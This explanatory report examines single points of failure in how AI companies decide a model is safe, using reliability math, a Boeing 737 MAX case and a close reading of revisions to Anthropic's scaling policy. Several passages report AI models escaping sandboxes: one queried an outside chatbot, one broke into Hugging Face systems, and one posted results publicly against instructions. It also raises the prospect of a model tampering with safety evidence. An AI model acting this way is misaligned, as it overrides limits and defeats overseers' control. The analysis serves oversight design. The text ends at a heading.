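# Single points of failure in the internal safety governance of AI developers

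## How an AI company decides whether a model is safe enough

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, and each mostly decides for itself whether a new model is safe enough to use and sell. Staff test the model and report their findings, executives decide what to do about them, and a board of directors supervises the executives. A single point of failure is a step in this process where one failure is enough to let a dangerous model through, because nobody else would catch it.

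The dangers are large and include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and models that escape their developers' control. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The severe harms it covers include any single incident in which a model materially helps kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

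### Thresholds and safeguards

Companies set out their rules for this decision in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The scores cover written commitments, not conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would score poorly. The paper also found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

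The core of a framework is an if-then rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company has to have safeguards in place, and if it cannot manage that, it should hold the model back. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers this duty, for example the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Safeguards make the ability less dangerous, and include filters that block certain requests, limits on who gets access, security against theft of the model, and monitoring of what the model does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

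OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches a "High" threshold before releasing it to users. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented preliminary evidence that its model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company also disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, concluding that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems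 without a person guiding each step.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgment, so it matters who decides. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic 2026).

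### From training to release

The governance chain has four links. The first is leadership commitment, meaning the promises the company's leaders have made, mostly in the safety framework. The second is internal review, in which staff test the model and report on its risks. The third is executive decision, made by the chief executive and perhaps one or two others. The fourth is oversight by the board of directors, which has final legal authority over the corporation and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

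A board's powers depend partly on the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that such a board could fire the chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court, so long as it had considered their interests through a reasonable process. Even if this commenter's reading of the law is right, the directors could choose not to act.

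Companies differ in how they review a newly trained model that is stronger than anything they sell, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents give a fair idea of the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

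At the end of training, the model sits in a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to the internet. Researchers run it under the safety framework and the company's security rules, and logs and alerts are passed on. The researchers and the on-call security staff are best placed to call a stop. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or an automated system has to give that order. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training exploited a flaw in the sandbox's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the work two and a half hours after that.

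Next, specialists test the model against the framework's thresholds. They look for dangerous knowledge, hacking skill, and signs that the model deceives its users or evades its limits. They put their results in a written assessment, which at Anthropic is a periodic Risk Report. Condensing hundreds of test runs into a document with a conclusion loses a lot of information, including odd results and partly explained failures, and people higher up get most of what they know about the model from that document. A reviewer who disagrees can object in writing, but the person who reads the objection decides whether it stops anything.

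An executive usually decides whether a model is safe enough. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), approve the report together. If the decision-makers approve internal use, employees start working with the model outside the sandbox. The board can object if it is told in time. Under Anthropic's policy, directors normally receive both the report and the decision after approval.

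Public release requires another round of tests and another executive decision under the same framework. The company writes a system card, a public summary of the model's abilities and safety tests. For its most capable models, it may also bring in outside evaluators, specialists who test the model under an agreement with the company. These evaluators can report unfavourable results, and in some cases publish them, but the executives still decide whether to release the model, and only the board can overrule them from within the company. After release, customers, journalists and rival researchers also examine the model, and the company can still restrict or withdraw it.

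As a model moves toward release, the number of people who know something about it grows slowly, then increases enormously on release day, but the number who can stop it hardly changes.

### Why internal use matters

A safety check done only at release cannot prevent harm that a model causes during earlier testing, and it never covers models that the company doesn't release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

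Internal use also gives a model access that no customer would grant. At OpenAI, a model in internal use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. Anthropic also raises the concern that a model used heavily inside an AI company could influence how the company trains later models and tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. If that happened, one bad decision about internal use would also damage later safety reviews.

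Outsiders see very little. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), visible problems in publicly released models bring scrutiny and often a fix, but there is no outside accountability for internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also found that external oversight of internal use is limited and that companies have little guidance on what to disclose. Until recently, even outside evaluators often saw only the finished model shortly before launch, as the testing organisation Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

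The frameworks have begun to cover internal models, but only under certain conditions. Anthropic's policy calls for the company to publish an analysis of an internal model if it determines that the model's risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research go well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. The analysis is due within 30 days of that determination, so the model may already have been in use for weeks by the time it is published. OpenAI's governance framework applies to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

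OpenAI has a reasonable counterargument that careful internal use is itself a safety test and catches problems that laboratory tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long stretches, that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. Staff noticed because they had limited the model's use and were monitoring it. They paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored access for a limited group.

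The same case also shows the limits of the argument. The model was told to post some results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them on a public website. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other people had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries in a public competition cited it. The leak happened to be harmless. Internal use works as a test when someone is monitoring the model and its first mistake is one the company can tolerate.

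### The test for a single point of failure

A link is a single point of failure if, when it fails, no one else would both learn of the danger and be able to stop it. People who meet only one of these conditions, such as someone with full authority who is never told of the danger, offer no protection.

Suppose the reviewers of the imagined model miss a dangerous ability because the model performed below its best in their tests. The executives and directors both read the same reassuring report, so they have no reason to use their power to stop the model. Internal review is then a single point of failure unless somebody outside the review team has tested the model separately. Now suppose the reviewers find the danger and report it, but the chief executive goes ahead anyway. If the directors have the report in time, they can still step in, so the executive decision is not a single point of failure.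 If they receive it a month later, or only in the chief executive's summary, the decision is a single point of failure, even though the organisation chart would look the same.

An external backstop is an outside party that can learn of a danger and stop it without the company's consent. It needs information about the model early enough to act on it, legal or practical power to halt the model's use, and a position that the company cannot revoke. Drug regulation comes close. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that pharmaceutical companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing, and the agency can halt a trial. An evaluator invited by an AI company may learn as much about a model as the agency learns about a drug. But the company can withdraw the invitation, and an evaluator who finds something alarming can do little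 more than tell people.

Links can fail in different ways, and the remedy depends on how they fail. Sometimes a link is missing, as when OpenAI's research model escaped in July while no monitoring was running on it. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% extra computing.

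A link can also exist but be bypassed. Suppose the executives approve the imagined model for a trial with fifty employees, and a product team in a hurry opens it to five thousand without asking for a new review. The paperwork for the trial is in order, but nobody has assessed the wider use. A better policy would not help much; the company would need a control that locks out the other employees until a reviewer signs off.

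A step in the decision process can also stay in place while the person or rule it depends on changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported one such reorganisation, though OpenAI disputes how the article describes it. The article also gave an argument for spreading the work out, that warnings can pile up in a central risk team without anyone acting on them. Rules change too. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise, on the reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. After a change like this, employees can follow the procedure exactly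 and still approve a model that the old rule would have held back.

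## How one failure can defeat several checks

A company with several safety checks may be safer than a company with one, because the board might catch what the reviewers miss. How much safer depends on whether each check can stop a model by itself and whether the checks tend to fail at the same time. Engineers who work on reactors and aircraft can calculate both, and most of their reasoning also applies to companies.

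### Steps in series, checks in parallel

To stop a dangerous model, somebody has to detect the danger and report it to a person with authority, that person has to decide to stop the model, and somebody has to carry out the order. Engineers call this a series system, meaning one that fails if any step fails. When the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Four steps that each work 90% of the time all work together 66% of the time. If there is a fifth, perhaps because the report has to get past a manager before it reaches the chief executive, the figure falls to 59%, and the company would fail to stop about two in five dangerous models.

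In a parallel system, the checks back each other up. Suppose three reviewers examine the same model, any one of them can block the release, and each misses a danger 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same danger only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Most companies mix the two. Suppose the three reviewers can only advise an executive, who makes the decision and heeds a correct warning 90% of the time. The company then stops 89.9% of dangerous models. With a single reviewer it would stop 81%, so the second and third help, but seven more would add less than 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI's advisory group is in roughly this position.

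### Cut sets

For complicated systems, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the outcome they want to prevent and works backward to the failures that could cause it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the US nuclear regulator published a handbook on the method in 1981, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, and NASA came to value fault trees after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

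A fault tree yields a list of cut sets. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page from a reliability software manual, defines a cut set as a set of basic events that together cause the unwanted outcome. A cut set is minimal if removing any event from it means the rest no longer cause that outcome. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with only one event. *Cut Sets* (2025) gives the example of a cooling loop that stops working if its heat exchanger, turbine or condenser fails, so the loop has three single points of failure.

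The same exercise works for an imaginary AI company. Two teams test each model separately, and either can raise the alarm. The chief executive decides what to do about a warning, and the board can overrule the decision. A single software control keeps employees from using a model before approval. A dangerous model then gets into use in any of three ways:

- both test teams miss the danger;
- the chief executive ignores a warning and the board fails to step in;
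- the software control fails.

If each of these five failures has an independent 10% chance of happening, a dangerous model gets into use about 12% of the time. Nearly all of that risk comes from the software control, the only single point of failure on the list. Making both test teams perfect would lower the figure only to about 11%, while adding a second, independent software control would lower it to about 3%.

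The calculation depends on a complete list, and a shared dependency is easy to leave out. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) tells analysts to look for missing single points of failure and for manual actions that back up automation. If both test teams in the example use the same questions, and those questions cannot bring out the dangerous ability, both teams will miss it. The shared questions are a single point of failure, even though the organisation chart shows two separate teams.

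### Checks that fail together

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". With machines, the cause might be vibration, heat or bad maintenance. In a company, it might be a deadline, a reorganisation or a change in what the leaders want.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company has three safety checks, any of which can stop a release. With probability 0.1, the leadership's priorities shift away from safety, perhaps because a rival is about to launch something better. Staff then have less time, managers discourage objections, and each check misses a danger with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each check misses it with probability 0.05. In each situation, the checks succeed or fail independently of one another.

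On average, each check misses 13.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05). Somebody who knew only this average and assumed independence would expect all three to miss 0.25% of the time (0.135³). The true figure is 7.3%:

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 0.073

That is about 30 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the cases where priorities have changed. The company would get little warning of this from its record. If it measured its checks in ordinary times, it would find that each one misses 5% of the time and expect all three to miss about one in 8,000 dangerous models, when the real rate is about one in 14.

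More checks of the same kind don't help much. With ten instead of three, all of them still miss a danger 3.5% of the time. Suppose the company keeps its three checks and adds one that its leaders cannot influence, with its own information and the power to stop the release. Even if this check misses 30% of dangers, the chance that all four miss one falls to 2.2%, which is lower than the company would get by adding seven more dependent checks. This is the main argument for internal audit, a team that reports to the board instead of to management, and for outside checks, provided they are independent.

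Engineers often use a simpler calculation, the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains that it attributes a share of a component's failures, β, to a common cause and the rest to random failures of that component alone. If each component fails with probability q, the common cause makes all of them fail together with probability βq. If checks each miss 13.5% of the time and β is 0.1, they all miss together 1.35% of the time, over five times the figure for independent checks. A β of about 0.54 would match the 7.3% in the leadership example.

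The model assumes that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states. It also ignores the chance that several components fail independently at the same time. Under these assumptions, adding a fourth check of the same kind, or many more, does not reduce the risk that all of them fail. This slightly understates the value of extra checks in the leadership example, where each check still has a 10% chance of working after priorities change. The model also treats the components as alike, and it needs a value for β. Engineers can estimate β from records of equipment failures, but AI companies have no comparable record of failed safety reviews, so any value for them would be a guess.

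### The cost of extra vetoes

Giving more people a veto also blocks more safe releases. If three independent reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of safe releases, at least one of them will object to 14% of those releases (1 − 0.95³). A company can block fewer safe releases by requiring more than one objection, but then it misses more dangers. The table assumes the same three reviewers, each of whom misses 10% of dangers.

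| Objections needed to stop a release | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. A wrong stop may delay a release by a few weeks and lose some revenue, which is minor compared with releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. But false alarms also affect how people treat real ones. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous and one objection is enough to stop a release. The reviewers will stop nearly all 20, along with about 140 safe models, so seven out of eight stops will be mistakes. An executive who sees that record may start to override objections, and if that becomes routine, the reviewers will no longer have an effective veto.

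### How people differ from components

In these calculations, a reviewer's error rate doesn't depend on what others do. But a reviewer who knows that two colleagues will check the same model may look less carefully. If all three do this and each independently misses half of all dangers, together they miss 12.5%, which is worse than one careful reviewer who misses 10%.

People also bargain. A reviewer who wants a month's delay might settle for an extra filter and sign the approval. The records would then show that the check passed, even though the reviewer still had doubts.

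The bigger problem is that executives hire reviewers, promote them and set their budgets, and over time may replace the difficult ones with people who share their views. Even if nobody intends it, checks that began as independent can become more alike each year without any change to the written procedure. For these reasons, the numbers above are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting how often a real company will fail.

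### A documented case: the Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people on board. In both, a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave it a false reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

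The sensor was a single point of failure for MCAS because one bad reading was enough to make it push the nose down when it shouldn't. It was not quite a single point of failure for the whole aircraft, because the pilots could still cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault but landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew what to do. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concludes that the crashes did not result from "a singular failure". Indonesian investigators listed reliance on one sensor as one of nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

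The pilots were a weak backup, partly because the faulty sensor also made their job harder. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, found that the sensor failure caused multiple effects in the cockpit that the crews could not manage (FAA (2020)). On more than 80% of MAX aircraft, the alert that should have told pilots the two sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the flight manual, with the FAA's approval, so pilots were unlikely to know it existed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Multiplying the chance of a sensor fault by the chance of an ordinary pilot error would therefore have badly understated the danger.

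The certification process had a similar weakness. The FAA has to approve an aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of this work on its behalf. The House committee reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and that by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. According to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reported in Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS, then delegated final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

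Boeing's delegated employees spotted the danger. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues at Boeing discounted those concerns, and they never reached the FAA. At least four knew about the 10-second simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Often no rule required them to. In the series system, detection worked but reporting failed, so the FAA, which could have refused approval, didn't know it had a reason to.

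Approval by Boeing's own senior staff didn't make up for this. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved a redesign in 2016 that let MCAS move the tail controls further at low speed. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, and that he had trusted the engineers' advice.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. It also found that extensive delegation does not compromise safety in itself if the regulator stays engaged. The FAA's limited knowledge fits the evidence better as an explanation than excessive delegation, because the FAA could have kept more of the tasks and still depended on Boeing to tell it what MCAS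 did.

Boeing's financial incentive to avoid simulator training was also a plausible common cause. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. The committee puts the total at between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the delegated employees agreed. The same incentive worked against both close scrutiny by the regulator and better training for the pilots, who were the last backup. The contract and the meeting notes are solid evidence of this incentive, but how much it drove each later decision is less certain. The MCAS redesign and the removal of MCAS from the manual happened within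 hours of each other, but the committee could not establish whether Boeing coordinated them.

Evidence on direct pressure is mixed. Of the delegated employees who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% perceived "undue pressure". The Joint Authorities Technical Review also heard of signs of such pressure on the MAX program. But according to Insurance Journal, the inspector general found that none of the pressure problems it had documented at Boeing in that period related directly to the MAX.

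The House committee also found that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on the MAX's rudder cables. Regulators in China, the European Union and Canada could act without permission from Boeing or the FAA, and they grounded the MAX before the FAA did, but only after the second crash.

To get the MAX flying again, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to activate only once per event. The FAA kept every approval related to the MCAS changes for itself and had a separate board, which included experts from NASA and the Air Force, review the work. Even so, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing's arrangements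 still did not make employees with delegated FAA authority independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

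## Safety commitments and who can change them

Safety governance at an AI developer starts with the company's own commitments. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or release models that it couldn't make acceptably safe, withdrew that promise in February 2026, and in November delayed training its next model anyway. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example of how a company makes a safety commitment and later withdraws it.

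### How a voluntary promise binds

A promise that nobody can enforce may still change what a company builds. Anthropic's early policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. A model above a certain capability threshold could not go on sale without the third level, ASL-3, so engineers had a reason to get those safeguards ready in time. Anthropic says this pressure led it to build classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The company switched on ASL-3 in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody knows what it would have built without the policy.

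Employees can also hold the company to its written commitments. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, at least 200 employees receive each final, unredacted Risk Report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on those reports. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. These checks work best for definite promises. Employees can report a missing Risk Report, but they have little to report if the company promised only to "strongly consider" something.

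Reputation matters most in hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He claims that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic should also lose recruits if it abandons a well-known practice.

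California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic meets those requirements through documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking the policy does not automatically breach those laws.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that voluntary practices can shape public policy without being ironclad. He hoped lawmakers would treat the practices as a floor for regulation if political will was strong. If it was weak, the practices might be the best anyone could get. This is a fair case for publishing a policy that may change, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs the promise to hold when a dangerous model is ready.

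### The original promise and its exceptions

The first version, dated September 19, 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training or deployment if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. The one narrow exception was an extreme emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments.

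The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection, and this put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

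The same revision moved several other decisions from fixed rules to judgment, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but instead triggered further testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. The maximum interval between full assessments rose from three months to six. Anthropic also dropped its plan to have the board approve tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for that to be practical. Instead, staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The revision also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for automating AI research.

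These changes had sensible reasons. For example, teams on a three-month schedule had been prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also kept the main promise, and still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

### What version 3.0 replaced it with

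Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. For each capability threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the second set, which are recommendations, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The gap between the industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan is widest for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Under the recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most capable states, would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model; that employees with full access, up to the chief executive, could not misuse it either; and that the model itself has no dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research,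 log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble, assess its models' behaviour systematically, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish Risk Reports with outside review.

The plan lists work to do rather than the result described in the recommendations, so Anthropic could finish everything on its list and still be unable to show that its model is safe. Under the old promise, that inability would have been a reason to stop.

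Anthropic put more detailed goals in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments." The company grades its own progress and says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it failed to reach it.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's case for the change has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The risk to society depends on what all developers do together.
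2. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
3. Some of the safeguards needed for more capable models are beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.
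4. Other companies and governments are unlikely to join in soon. Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and the US government has put competitiveness first.

An unconditional promise would eventually force Anthropic either to stop alone, which might make the world less safe, or to define the higher safety levels so loosely that it could comply. Anthropic rejected the second option as contrary to the spirit of the policy and chose to rewrite the promise before reaching those levels.

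The first premise is hard to dispute. The third is well supported, but if no company can protect a model from theft by a major state, that is a reason not to build the model as well as a reason to change the security standard. The evidence for the fourth has weakened since February. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord on superintelligence that advocated putting outside evaluators inside AI companies.

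Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If one company stops, the chance falls only to 34%, and perhaps less far if its customers and researchers move to the other four. If all five continue and halve their own risk, it falls to 23%. With numbers like these, a company that gets the others to improve does more good than one that quits.

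But each of the five companies can truthfully claim that if it alone stopped, the danger would fall by about a sixth. If all five carry on for that reason, the risk stays at 41%. The argument explains why a single company would not want to stop, but it doesn't show that the result is acceptable. Anthropic accepts something close to this, since it wants outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety arguments.

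The second premise is also in some tension with Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." The strategy assumes that rivals copy responsible practices, and a pause might be one of them. Two companies paused in one summer, but this is weak evidence that rivals copy pauses, because both pauses followed security incidents and neither company needed the other's example. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a separate problem in that a company racing at the front also draws its rivals into racing. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate," thinks speeding up the field is a poor trade for spreading them.

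Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen." Changing a rule in advance is more honest than quietly breaking it under pressure. But Anthropic also gave up its most important promise before it had required a long pause, so nobody found out whether the company would have kept it.

### What still depends on competitors

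Version 3.0 retained some promises to delay, but made them conditional on the state of competition between AI developers. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
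| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table doesn't cover a close race against a less careful rival, which is the case the argument is about. Version 3.0 required no delay in that case. Version 3.4 adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in situations the table leaves out. This is better than saying nothing, but Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

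The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

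The difference matters most when developers know little about their competitors, which is usually the case. OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before it can relax its safeguards, so they stay in place by default, whereas Anthropic is free to continue until it has the evidence about its rivals that would trigger its duty to delay. However, OpenAI itself judges whether a change adds meaningfully to the risk.

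Anthropic has a check that OpenAI's clause lacks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the Risk Report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board, as well as the usual two signatures. The report must also explain how Anthropic compares with its competitors and how much the comparison affected the decision. The weakness is that the people who write and approve the report are well placed to decide how much of their argument depends on competitors, and therefore whether the extra approval is needed.

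### Who can amend the policy

Anthropic's amendment rule did not change between versions 3.0 and 3.4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

Anthropic's chief executive cannot rewrite the policy alone. The board could refuse the change, and the Trust could object, although it cannot veto the text. Outsiders are not guaranteed advance notice, so Anthropic can publish a weaker policy and approve a model under it on the same day. Employees or journalists who might have objected would find out too late.

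A company can also avoid a commitment by interpreting it loosely, without amending it. The two people who propose changes to the policy also apply it when they approve Risk Reports, and one of them, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application." Only amendments need the board's approval. If the two wanted to go ahead with a doubtful model, a generous reading of the existing policy would attract less attention than an amendment.

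Amendments since February have changed the text in small steps. Some gave more power to people outside management. The Trust must now approve the choice of outside reviewers, rather than only being consulted, and it can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Others did the opposite. Version 3.0 required feedback on each Risk Report from "separate internal reviewers", while version 3.4 calls only for comprehensive internal feedback. Under version 3.0, all staff with ordinary clearance were also to receive the unredacted report, but many now get a lightly redacted one.

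Anthropic also rewrote the capability thresholds. In version 3.0, a model met the automated research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate, plausibly because of AI and in a way that seems likely to be self-reinforcing. The baseline is now the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI. This makes the threshold harder to meet if progress sped up after 2024 for reasons other than AI, though counting expected progress makes it easier to meet.

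Doubling the rate of AI progress is more demanding than it sounds, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, so the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

These changes were public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the thresholds, redactions and review process since the previous report. Readers can follow every edit, but they have to compare long documents line by line to see which way the policy is drifting.

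### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

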